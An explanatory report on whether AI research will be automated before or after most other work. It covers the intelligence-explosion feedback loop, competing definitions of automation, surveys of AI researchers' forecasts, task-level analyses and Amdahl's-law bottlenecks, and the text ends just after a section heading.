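# Whether AI research will be among the first or the last kinds of work that AI automates

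## What "first" and "last" mean here

AI research is the work of making AI systems better. It includes coming up with ideas, writing code, running experiments, training new models, and deciding what to try next. Frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models, employ thousands of researchers, and AI systems now write most of the code inside these companies. Forecasters disagree about how soon AI will do the rest of AI research, and about whether that will happen before AI takes over most other work or only after it has taken over much of it.

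The order matters because AI research produces better AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems that are good at AI research add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems, which add to it again. The loop can run quickly as long as the improvements are in software, because a company can use a new model in its own research almost at once, while better chips require factories that take years to build. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traces the idea to the computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1964 of an "intelligence explosion" that would follow the first machine smarter than people. Whether each cycle would be faster than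 the last is a separate dispute.

If AI masters AI research early, the loop can start while people still do most other work. AI inside a few companies might then improve very fast while most workplaces stay much as they are now, and outsiders might notice little until those companies put the new systems to use. If AI masters AI research late, the AI that starts the loop can already do most jobs. That is close to what forecasters call transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy or society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

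Chan and colleagues and the forecasters at AI Futures (2025) expect AI research to be automated early. In their 2025 Epoch AI essay, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett predict that it will happen late. Different definitions explain some, but not all, of the disagreement.

### One improvement, from idea to decision

To see what AI research consists of, suppose a researcher at a frontier company suspects that a model would learn more from the same computing power if it saw the easier training texts first. The team has a dozen ideas on its list, so someone has to decide whether this one is worth a week of work. The researcher changes the program that feeds text to the model and writes a test that can show whether the new order helps. They then train several small models, half with the old order and half with the new, and monitor the runs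 in case one crashes overnight.

The new order does two percent better, but that result is harder to interpret than it sounds. The gain could be chance, or the change could have let some of the test questions into the training texts. The gain could also be real in a small model and vanish in one a thousand times larger. Somebody then decides whether to pay for a bigger trial, drop the idea, or use the new order in the core training run, the long and expensive run that makes the company's next model.

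OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes much the same chain and warns that a failure at any step can hold up the whole process. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, divides the work more finely. It lists over sixty tasks in six phases, from deciding what to work on through design, building, running and analysis to communicating the findings. Toner and colleagues sort the tasks by who does them. Research engineers write and debug code and keep experiments running, while research scientists come up with hypotheses, interpret surprising results and divide up the computing power. In the example, the engineer does the middle steps and the scientist does those at the beginning and end.

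Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a small-scale test of the middle part, which the company gives each new version of its model Claude. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It repeatedly rewrites the code, runs it and times it. By April 2026 the best version had reached a speedup of about 52 times, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach four times. But people had set the goal and the measure of success beforehand. In the training-order example, that would mean giving Claude the idea and the measure of success while people kept the decision.

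The answer also depends on what counts as AI research. Toner and colleagues include the design and manufacture of better chips, insofar as it improves AI, while Chan and colleagues concentrate on software. On the wider definition, AI research isn't fully automated until machines can run a chip factory, which makes any date for full automation much later. This report uses the narrower definition, which leaves out the factories, because the dispute between the camps makes most sense that way.

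### Three meanings of "automated"

A weak meaning of "automated" is that AI helps with most of the tasks. The researcher asks an AI system for the data-feeding code and a list of possible reasons for the two percent, then checks all of it. Toner and colleagues use the word even more loosely, for any use of AI that speeds up AI research, so by their definition AI research is already automated.

A stronger claim is that AI does most of the tasks under supervision. For example, a researcher might write three sentences about training order in the evening and have a finished experiment and a recommendation by morning. The researcher still sets the goal, corrects the work along the way and approves the result.

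Full automation is an even stronger standard, under which AI does the whole job at least as well and as cheaply as people and needs no human worker. An AI system would come up with the training-order idea, choose it over the other eleven, and decide whether it goes into the core run.

These are points on a scale, and sources divide the scale differently. Epoch AI rates each of its sixty-odd tasks from 0 to 5. A 2 means AI assists while a person mostly leads the work and reviews everything, a 4 means AI completes most of a task from a high-level request and a person approves the output, and a 5 means AI works with little or no human involvement. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses "automation" for everything from AI suggesting hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers carrying out every stage.

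Company announcements are easy to misread for this reason. OpenAI declared in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that works under human direction and can finish clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take an experienced researcher several days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI describes the system it is building as one that works under human supervision, although the name suggests that it would do the whole job. Anthropic's figures vary widely depending on what is measured. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic accepted into its codebase in May 2026. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August, up from 1% in March. Neither figure measures full automation, because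 people still choose the goals.

On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the evaluation group METR, proposes asking how much output a sector would lose if all the people left, instead of counting automated tasks. The two measures differ in farming, where tractors and combine harvesters do most of the heavy work, but output would fall by 100% if no human could farm. Cotra calls a sector "adequate" once machines alone could make some progress, however slow. It reaches "parity" when losing the machines would hurt more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left, as already happens in chess.

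Cotra counts AI research as fully automated if the leading AI company could fire its entire technical staff and its technical progress would slow by less than 25%. Cotra admits that this threshold is arbitrary. It is also looser than the definition of full automation above, since a company that slowed by a fifth would meet it but still have a use for people. Cotra guesses that AI research has not reached even adequacy, and that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor) would get stuck within weeks if left alone, but would not be very surprised to learn otherwise. Cotra warns that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple the median forecast.

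### What AI can do and what employers use

A job can be open to automation for years before anybody automates it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of AI researchers, tells respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". It counts an occupation as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, leaving out cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

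Respondents may not have followed the instruction. The survey asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The two questions are nearly the same, but the typical date for occupations was about 70 years later. The survey team does not know why, but suggests that people asked about occupations may picture employers actually replacing workers.

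The gap between capability and adoption can be wide in ordinary business. OpenAI's GDPval tests AI systems on realistic tasks from a wide range of jobs, and Epoch AI notes that models matched industry experts on it soon after its release, while the effects on the economy stayed muted. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) collects thousands of workers' evaluations of AI output on tasks from their own labor market. It cautions that it measures only capability, and that "last-mile" costs, the expense of fitting a system into a particular workplace, could limit adoption, especially in smaller firms.

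Frontier companies have a much shorter delay between a model being able to do a task and people using it for that task. Their researchers often start using a new model before the public can, as Toner and colleagues found, and they know its strengths and weaknesses because they built it. So AI research will come earlier in a ranking of jobs by adoption than in a ranking by capability, even if the two camps agree on every fact about the models.

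### Compared with which jobs

Chan and colleagues' phrase "before most other work" covers all work, including plumbing and nursing, and a large part of that work is physical. Anyone who expects robots to lag behind software will find it easy to agree that AI research will be automated before most other work. But the claim is of little help in judging how AI research compares with desk work such as accounting.

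Other forecasts in the early camp compare AI research only with other thinking work. AI Futures models a sequence of milestones: first an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff, then one that makes all its human researchers obsolete, and later one that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Similarly, Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks* reports Cotra's expectation that by the early 2030s AI will outperform the best human experts at any task a person can do remotely from a computer, with physical work following within a year or two.

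Erdil and Barnett compare research with the general workforce, and the jobs they expect AI to take over first include both desk work and shop-floor work, such as those of retail workers, estate agents and IT professionals. They also rank research of every kind, while the early camp ranks only AI research. Their example is the medical scientist, who handles toxic materials and prepares tissue samples. AI researchers do neither, so a late date for scientists in general does not by itself imply a late date for AI research. When asked on the Dwarkesh Podcast whether a remote-worker AI had to do most or all of what people can do remotely, Erdil answered "literally everything".

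Computer jobs alone are a large class of work. Epoch AI estimated that automating all remote work would double the size of the economy even in its most conservative scenario. An AI that had taken over every computer job except AI research would already be close to transformative. For the feedback loop, the rank of AI research among occupations therefore matters less than how much other work people are still doing when AI takes over AI research.

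### A timetable for four jobs

The timetable below is invented. It gives the year, counted from an arbitrary start, when AI can first reach each level in four jobs.

| Job | AI helps with most tasks | AI does most tasks under supervision | AI does the whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researcher | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 11 |
| Customer support agent | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 |
| Bookkeeper | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 8 |
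| Electrician | Year 7 | Year 12 | Year 15 |

AI research comes first in the columns for help and supervised work, but third in the column for the whole job. In this made-up world, a bottleneck task holds it back, meaning a task that AI cannot yet do and that limits the pace of the whole job. AI systems write the code and run the experiments from year 3, but they cannot reliably judge which ideas deserve a large training run until year 11. Two forecasters could agree on every entry and still disagree about whether AI research is automated early or late, because one looks at year 3 and the other at year 11.

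Without the electrician, only computer jobs remain, and AI research goes from third of four to last of three even though none of the dates change.

Differences in adoption speed can reverse the order again. Suppose a frontier company hands a job to AI one year after AI becomes able to do it, and other employers take seven years. AI then takes over all of AI research in year 12, customer support in year 13, bookkeeping in year 15 and the electrician's work in year 22. AI research is automated first, even though AI could have replaced support agents and bookkeepers years earlier.

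When the feedback loop starts depends on these choices. If supervised work is enough to start it, it could begin in year 3, when people in the other three jobs still do most of their own work. If AI must be able to do the whole job, the loop can't begin until year 11, and by then AI can already do everything a support agent or a bookkeeper does.

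## How AI researchers ranked their own job

For decades, it seemed obvious that AI research would be among the last kinds of work to be automated. An AI that could do AI research could also build the AI systems needed for any other job, so those jobs would soon be automated too.

This argument puts AI research last only if almost no time passes between the first automated AI researcher and the automation of everything else. If other work took ten more years to automate, because somebody still had to build the robots or collect the data, AI research would have been automated ten years earlier.

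I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected the machine to set off an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

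Under Good's definition, an ultraintelligent machine must beat people at every intellectual activity, so by the time it started an intelligence explosion it could already do every other desk job. Good did not discuss a machine that was excellent at designing machines but bad at other work, such as selling houses, and did not expect a long period in which machines could do some intellectual jobs but not others. Good thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human intelligence, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost.

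### Moravec's landscape

A metaphor from the 1990s shaped the later discussion as much as Good's essay did. Alan Thompson's *AI: The Great Flood* (2023) reprints the passage, in which the roboticist Hans Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape and computer performance to a slowly rising flood. Arithmetic and rote memorization are in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess are in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the peaks. Moravec thought people find the peak abilities easy because they were long important for survival.

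AI design is not one of Moravec's peaks. If anything, the passage supports an early date for automating AI research, since the closest thing to research in it is theorem proving, which Moravec places well below the skills of an electrician or a shop assistant.

The physicist Max Tegmark added AI design to the landscape twenty years later in the book *Life 3.0*, which includes Tegmark's drawing of it. Tegmark described a "critical sea level" at which machines become able to design AI. People improve the machines until the water reaches that level, but afterward the machines can improve each other, and the remaining land may flood quickly. This could happen even if AI design isn't the highest ground, so a good deal of other work could still be above water when machines learn to do it.

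Tegmark set a higher threshold in a TED talk, *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*. In the talk, AI becomes the main driver of further AI progress only after it reaches artificial general intelligence, which Tegmark defined as matching human intelligence at all tasks. This clearly places AI research among the last kinds of work to be automated, while the book leaves the order open.

Tegmark likes to think of the threshold for AI design as the threshold for universal intelligence, meaning that an AI past it could, with enough time and resources, make itself able to do anything. The economist Robin Hanson disputed this in *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, a review of Tegmark's book on the blog Overcoming Bias. As Hanson reads it, Tegmark needs an AI that first becomes smarter in the abstract and then picks up particular skills with little data or hardware. People don't learn that way. Students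 mostly acquire specific skills, and they struggle to apply a lecture to a slightly different exam question a month later.

Hanson was mainly arguing against the idea that one AI could suddenly take over the world, but his objection also weakens the case that AI research will be automated last. If skill at designing AI doesn't carry over to other work, AI could take over AI research and still need years of separate development before it could do accounting or nursing.

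### The 2016 survey

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and various co-authors surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 about when AI would exceed human performance. The 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), went to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 responded.

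Some respondents estimated the years by which an event would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of happening. Others estimated its chance of happening within 10, 25 and 50 years. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. For each job, the table shows how many years after 2016 the averaged curve for full automation reached 50 percent, grouped by the region where respondents took their first degree.

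| Job | Europe | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| Retail salesperson | 19 | 20 | 10 |
| Surgeon | 46 | 41 | 31 |
| AI researcher | 80 | 124 | 109 |
| All jobs | 131 | 169 | 104 |

All three groups expected AI to automate their own job long after the other three jobs in the survey. The Europeans expected it to automate AI research 34 years after surgery, and the other two groups expected a gap of about 80 years.

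The researchers didn't rank their own job quite last, though. Europeans expected some other job to outlast the AI researcher by about 50 years, and North Americans by 45. That is hard to reconcile with Good's argument that an automated AI researcher would quickly automate the remaining work.

The Asian respondents' two forecasts can't both be right, because they put the automation of all jobs five years before the automation of AI research, which is one of those jobs. The likeliest explanation is noise. Only 97 people in the whole survey answered the question about all jobs, so each regional figure for that question comes from a small group.

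The gap between the dates for all tasks and for all occupations is too large to be noise, and it also appeared in the 2023 survey. In 2016, Asian respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task within 30 years and North Americans within 74, yet both groups expected people to go on working as AI researchers for another 50 to 80 years after that. Different people answered the two questions, so perhaps no individual held both views. Still, a forecast that moves by decades with the wording is weak evidence about the date. It is somewhat better evidence about how respondents ranked the four jobs, since respondents dated all four in the same format.

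### The change between 2022 and 2023

The later surveys were larger, with 738 responses in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. For the 2023 survey, the team invited authors from six conferences instead of two and offered $50, and about 15 percent of those it reached took part.

In 2023, 774 respondents estimated when the same four jobs would be automated, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* sorts their answers into broad job families. Computer and mathematical work came first with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77, healthcare with 56 and management with 49.

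This is weaker support for "last" than it sounds. The 91 answers come to about one in eight of the group, and the job family includes programmers and statisticians as well as AI researchers. Respondents had also just estimated when the job of AI researcher would be automated, which may have put it in their minds. But the high count for the sciences suggests they expected research in general to be automated late, and weren't simply flattering their own profession.

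Among respondents who named years for fixed probabilities, the average date for automating the job of AI researcher (with extreme answers trimmed) was about 22 years earlier in 2023 than in 2022. The margin of error is wide, from 9 to 35 years. The date for surgeons moved about 6 years earlier and the date for retail salespeople about 3, while the date for truck drivers hardly moved. Only the dates for the occupation each respondent named as "last" and for all jobs together shifted by more.

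Adding new conferences to the survey doesn't explain the shift. In the published version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the predicted date for automating AI researchers differs by less than half a year between authors from the old conferences and the rest. A likelier cause is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys. Compared with 2016, respondents in both later surveys also expected truck drivers, surgeons and salespeople to be automated later and AI researchers earlier, which narrowed the gap between those jobs and AI research.

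The two-decade shift in about fourteen months is also a reason to doubt the survey method. The true date can't have moved that much, so at least one survey was far off.

### Who answered, and what the survey asked

Industry researchers, the people best placed to watch AI take over AI research, were the least likely to respond. They were only 61 percent as common in a sample of respondents as in a sample of people who had ignored the invitation. People also skipped the question about "AI researcher" most often, although about 90 percent of those who saw it in its fixed-probabilities form answered.

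The question format also affected the forecasts. The typical forecast for machines that can do every task was 17 years among people who named years and 34 years among people who gave probabilities for fixed years. The team doesn't know which format is more accurate, so it averages them.

Respondents were not asked for their reasons. Someone might have put AI research late because of Good's argument, or because people know the difficulties of their own job and underrate those of truck driving, and the results can't show which.

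The questions about a feedback loop also follow Good's order. The survey team asked respondents to suppose that machines could already do every task, and then asked about an argument that technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years if AI did nearly all research and development. The typical respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. Respondents who expected the loop to start while most people still had jobs could not say so in answering that question.

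### Forecasts that events have overtaken

In 2017 Grace and colleagues pointed out that the experts had predicted many of the milestones within a decade, so the experts' reliability could be checked by then. The 2023 survey allowed an earlier check. About 250 people estimated when each of its 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it within a year.

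Respondents gave all but six of the tasks at least an even chance within ten years. One of the six was physical: wiring a new house, which they put 17 years away. The other five were all research:

- working out the equations that govern a virtual world (12 years)
- replicating a published machine-learning study (12 years)
- running a new machine-learning study and writing a paper good enough for a leading conference (19 years)
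- routinely proving new theorems that top mathematics journals would publish (22 years)
- solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics (27 years)

So in 2023 AI researchers expected a machine to wire a house before it could write one of their own papers.

The mathematics forecast was the first to look wrong. In September 2026, just under three years after the survey closed, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that a large team of AI agents had found. Navier–Stokes is one of the Millennium Prize problems, which the survey question had given as an example. A median of 27 years allows for some chance of early success, so a single result can't refute the forecast, but respondents had put this task further away than any of the other 38.

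The 19-year forecast for a machine-learning paper also looks too late. It was for a system that receives a one-sentence research question, carries out the study and writes the paper with no further help. OpenAI's "research intern" already comes close, although it still works under human direction.

Respondents' forecasts for both tasks were too late, which is a reason to expect that their forecast for automating the AI researcher is also too late. The size of that error is harder to judge, because an AI researcher often has to choose the question and decide what would count as an answer. The machine-learning task starts from a question that somebody else has chosen, and an open problem in mathematics comes with an agreed statement of what would count as a solution.

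By 2026, the possibility of an early date appeared in official reports. In the *International AI Safety Report*, which drew on work by the Forecasting Research Institute and the OECD, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) considered it plausible that AI progress could slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030. They gave AI systems that begin to speed up AI research as an example of what might cause the acceleration. OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 falls 68 years before the earliest of the three regional dates from 2016.

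These forecasts, however, are of different events. For Bengio and colleagues, AI only has to speed up the research, and OpenAI's system would still work under supervision, while Grace's respondents estimated when full automation would happen.

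## The tasks in AI research and which ones lag

The surveys asked AI researchers when their whole job would be automated. In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) instead divided the job into six areas, based on hour-long interviews with eight researchers and engineers for Epoch AI. Four of them had helped develop large language models, at frontier companies or on leading open-source projects. Eight people can't represent a field, but they described their daily work in far more detail than a questionnaire allows.

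| Area | What it includes | How easily AI could automate it, as Owen summed up the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Creating hypotheses | Choosing a research direction | Harder |
| | Turning an idea into a plan of experiments | Unclear |
| Designing experiments | Writing a first working version | Easier |
| | Making existing code faster or fit for large scale | Unclear |
| | Debugging | Easier |
| Running experiments | Organizing training across many chips | Unclear |
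| | Monitoring runs | Easier |
| Analyzing results | Working out why a system behaved as it did | Harder |
| Communication | Mostly informal talk within a project | Not assessed |
| Studying other work | Mostly reading early in a project | Not assessed |

Researchers move back and forth between these areas. Someone testing a new design may get a strange result, form a hypothesis about its cause, and run a smaller experiment inside the larger one. Coding and debugging took up much of the interviewees' time. Planning took little time, but six of the eight stressed its importance, because a dull topic limits the value of all the work that follows.

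Owen also asked what AI would do over the next five years, until about 2029. Two interviewees expected agents to write the code and run the experiments from a description in ordinary language, which would cover half or more of their work, based on how they said they spent their time. Two others expected little beyond better coding assistants, and one person called a productivity gain of 20 to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. The remaining four expected useful help but little full automation.

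All eight interviewees, though, expected AI to automate coding and debugging before it could form hypotheses or analyze results. Some worried about reliability, since a researcher who has to read every line of an AI's code may save no time. Others pointed out that much of the job, such as sorting out faults in a large cluster of chips, never appears in published papers, so a model has little to learn it from. One interviewee doubted that handing over the code would help at all. This person argued that in new research, you learn which decisions went into the code by writing it yourself, and you need to know them when something breaks.

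The two boldest forecasts came closest. OpenAI announced its "research intern" only two years into the five-year period. The forecast about the order has also held up fairly well, with some surprises. Debugging was expected to be one of the easier tasks, but *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents also failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, which means running a finished model for its users. Inference code has to be fast and cheap to run at a very large scale, so it resembles the performance work that Owen's interviewees were unsure about. Forecasts therefore need narrower categories than "coding".

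### Sixty tasks rated from 0 to 5

Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho of Epoch AI made a much more detailed list in 2026. They started from O*NET, a database of about 1,000 American jobs that economists use to study automation. The O*NET job closest to a researcher at a frontier AI company has 15 tasks. The first, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", could describe almost anything an engineer does.

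They built their own list by reading earlier work and brainstorming, and split any task whose parts they thought AI might take over at very different times. The "Run" phase, for example, has separate headings for monitoring training runs, keeping the hardware healthy, and keeping the service for users reliable. They divided tasks that need judgement, or "taste", especially finely, such as deciding whether to scale up a new training recipe, because people disagree most about when AI will acquire it. This makes the list more useful for spotting what lags, but it also means that a simple count of automated tasks depends on how finely they were divided.

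The three then rated how much AI helps with each task. A 0 means AI adds nothing, and a 1 means it occasionally helps with looking something up or polishing a draft. At 3, AI does large chunks of the work under close direction while a person makes the decisions and fits the pieces together. They call the ratings quite subjective and suggest replacing them with better measurements, such as tests inside the companies or surveys of researchers. They published the list in a newsletter, and Epoch AI notes that its posts give their authors' views and not necessarily the organization's.

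*ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on building an open model for mathematics and web research, describes two episodes that show why AI can take over some tasks more easily than others. After the team restarted a training job, its speed fell from 585 to 554 trillion operations per second on each chip. Clearing the chips' memory every hundred steps restored the speed to 585, so it was clear that the fix had worked. Later the team found that discarding about half of its fine-tuning examples raised the average score on six tests from 67.78 to 68.83, but one reasoning score rose by ten points while some others fell. Whether that counts as an improvement depends on what the model is for, which can't be decided from test scores alone.

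*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of systems that automate research, describes a similar divide in science more generally. The systems are strong at searching, drafting and coding, but much weaker at validating results, rejecting bad ones and handling exceptions.

OpenAI has sorted its researchers' use of coding agents by Epoch AI's six phases. It reports that code was the largest category in January 2026 and that technical help and the monitoring of runs had grown substantially by August, while high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the text agents produced. Text volume is a poor measure of planning, though, because a plan may fill one paragraph and the code that carries it out several thousand lines. Planning would therefore look small in these figures even if agents did all of it.

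The few decisions at the top of Epoch AI's list include which experiment to run next, whether to commit a large amount of computing power to a project, and what goes into the company's main model (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*). On the same scale, Anthropic placed over 90% of its own research work at level 3 or above in August 2026, and none at level 5.

### How a few slow tasks limit the whole

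Suppose a project takes people 100 hours. If AI does half of that work ten times as fast, those 50 hours shrink to 5, but the other 50 remain. The project now takes 55 hours, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast.

In general, if *a* is the share of working time that AI takes over and *s* is how many times faster AI does that share, then

overall speed = 1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*)

The term 1 − *a* is the time people still spend, and *a*/*s* is the time AI needs for its part. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who used the same reasoning in the 1960s to show that adding processors helps little when part of a program can't be divided among them.

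| Share AI takes over (*a*) | Speed-up on that share (*s*) | Hours left out of 100 | Overall speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 50 + 5 = 55 | 1.8 times |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 + 9 = 19 | 5.3 times |
| 0.9 | unlimited | 10 + 0 = 10 | 10 times |

In the last row, AI does nine-tenths of the work instantly, but the project still takes 10 hours because people do the rest. Faster AI wouldn't shorten it further, so a company at that point can gain only by giving AI some of the remaining work. If AI's part takes no time, raising AI's share of the hours from 50% to 60% increases the overall speedup from 2 to 2.5 times, while raising it from 80% to 90% increases the speedup from 5 to 10 times. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that a company loses more by reserving the last tasks for people as fewer of those tasks remain.

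In the middle row, the tasks AI can't do grow from a tenth of the project to more than half, 10 hours out of 19. OpenAI expects the same shift, with the least automatable tasks taking up more and more of its researchers' effort and becoming the bottlenecks. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become a bottleneck because Claude writes code so fast, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person.

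Time spent checking the AI's work greatly affects these estimates. If the AI's code in the first row needs 20 hours of human inspection, the 50 hours of work shrink to 25 instead of 5, and the project goes only 1.3 times as fast. Owen's interviewees were worried about this in 2024 when they talked about reliability.

The formula uses hours, but task ratings don't include them. If AI did 54 of 60 tasks but the remaining six took half of everyone's week, *a* would be 0.5, not 0.9. Owen suggested measuring how researchers spend their time as a next step, but even that would miss some work. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, an essay on AI forecasting, argues that a large research project contains a lot of "dark matter", work that fits no category on a task list. If a fifth of the hours went to such work, an AI that did nine-tenths of the listed work would cover only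 72% of the job, and the overall speed-up would be 2.8 times instead of 5.3.

### Where the formula misleads

The formula applies to a project done the same way before and after automation, but researchers change how they work once some tasks take little effort.

For one thing, researchers do more of whatever has become faster. The project with 90 hours of coding and 10 of deciding would take 55 hours if coding became ten times faster and the researcher built five versions of the experiment instead of one. By the old methods, the same five versions would have taken 460 hours, so the speed-up looks like 8.4 times. But nobody would have spent 460 hours on the project, because the four extra versions weren't worth that much time. The true gain is between 5.3 and 8.4 times. The lower figure counts only the work people used to do, while the higher one counts each extra version as if it were worth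 the 90 hours it would once have taken. Company statistics on lines of code or numbers of experiments also overvalue the extra work.

Some tasks may also disappear. Denain, Kwon and Ho mention the memo that sums up a project's findings, which AI systems might not need if they can communicate with one another in other ways. If such a memo took 4 of the 10 remaining hours, dropping it would raise the overall speed from 5.3 to 6.7 times without any improvement in the AI. They also allow that future AI could make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, in which case a list of human tasks would miss what mattered. New tasks, such as supervising a dozen agents at once, also appear and lower the overall speed.

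People can now replace judgement with many automated trials. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes a minimal loop of this kind by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which an agent edits a training script, tests the result, and keeps or discards the change. The agent doesn't need a theory of why a change should help. The team in the training-order example had to pick one of a dozen ideas for a week of work, but it could try them all if an agent could test each one overnight.

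Trials can replace judgement only where they take few resources and the results are easy to interpret. *TastyBench*, a proposal for testing research judgement in language models, treats good taste as a multiplier on computing power, since a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from fewer runs. An AI without taste can compensate by running more experiments, but this uses more computing power, which is also limited. Testing many ideas also produces more flukes. If a useless idea has a 5% chance of looking good by luck, the chance that at least one of twelve useless ideas looks good is 46%. Telling a fluke from a real improvement requires analyzing the results, which is one of the tasks that lag.

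A company can perhaps afford only one full-scale core training run, and small trials are an unreliable guide to how it will turn out. So an automated experiment loop can take over the choice of small experiments long before it takes over the more expensive decisions about the core run.

### Some areas of research go faster than others

AI research includes work as different as speeding up a training program and working out what it would mean for an AI to share human goals. One forecaster scored ten areas of AI research on how soon AI might make progress ten times as fast. Five were in capability research, which makes AI systems more able, and five were in safety research, which tries to keep them under control and harmless. The scores, from 1 to 10, combined seven factors, with the most weight on how clear the feedback is and whether progress depends on labor or computing power.

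Capability research averaged 6.5 and safety research 5.2. Training efficiency and the software that lets a model act as an agent scored highest, at a little over 7. Alignment theory, the study of how to give AI systems the right goals in principle, scored lowest, at 4. The gap is largely due to some fields giving clearer feedback on progress than others. An engineer who makes training more efficient can measure the time saved, while alignment theorists may disagree for years about whether an argument is progress.

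The exception is pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. It scored 5.4, below three of the five safety areas, because each serious experiment uses so much computing power. Without that factor it would have scored 6.7, above all five. The safety areas in the middle also vary quite a bit. The forecaster expects AI to speed up tests for dangerous abilities, which involve a lot of ordinary engineering, well before it speeds up theory.

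These scores are rough. The forecaster spent about a week on them, averaged their own ratings with those of three AI models, and warned that the results are sensitive to the weights. The scores give an order but no dates, though the order follows from differences in the work that don't depend on the exact numbers. Under the formula, unless researchers change how they work, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over at least 90% of the hours, which is much easier to imagine in training efficiency than in alignment theory.

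A company-wide average can hide how far automation has gone in one line of research. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people may remain slightly involved in most of a company's work while AI already leads every task in one line of research. Improvements in that line could follow one another with almost no human help, long before anyone would describe the company's research as automated.

AI research can be automated early by share of tasks but late as a whole job. AI already does much of the coding and monitoring that used to fill researchers' days, but researchers still make a few decisions about direction and scale. Those decisions take up few hours, and their results may not be clear for months. The task share is therefore a weak basis for forecasting when the whole job will be automated, because an AI that goes from doing 90% of the tasks to 95% may be no closer to doing the remaining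 5%.

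## Reasons AI research could be automated early

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published by 22 researchers in September 2026, gives four reasons to think AI may well take over AI research before most other work. The work is mostly digital, and it has many clear measures of success. Automating it would give a company a large advantage over its rivals. AI companies also know this work better, and have more data on it, than anyone else. The 22 include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark and Anton Korinek of Anthropic. Both companies are trying to automate AI research, so these three have inside knowledge and a stake in the answer.

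### Digital work on scarce chips

AI researchers do almost everything on a computer, so an AI can take over their tasks without a robot. An AI can also practice this work more easily than work in a hospital ward, which can't be copied. A company can copy a project's code, data and tools, let a thousand agents work on separate copies, and delete the failed attempts.

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) used language models to rate how easily an AI could learn each of 17,951 tasks from the US job database O*NET by practising in software. Tasks that need a human body, 43.9% of the total, scored zero. On a scale from 0 to 100, computer and mathematical occupations averaged 56.1, office and administrative jobs 53.2, and construction 7.6. On this measure, being digital gives AI research a large advantage over construction but only a small one over office work.

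Digital research also depends on physical chips. In early 2025, Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argued that frontier companies run short of computing power for experiments long before they run short of researchers. It quotes a Google DeepMind researcher's guess that the company's Gemini program would go about five times faster with ten times the computing power.

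Running agents takes chips that could otherwise run experiments. If an agent's ideas are 90% as good as those of the best people, a company should therefore use none of the agent's ideas, because the people's experiments are a better use of the chips. This reasoning applies much less to writing the code for experiments than to choosing them, and frontier companies have handed most of the coding to AI.

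### Results that a computer can check

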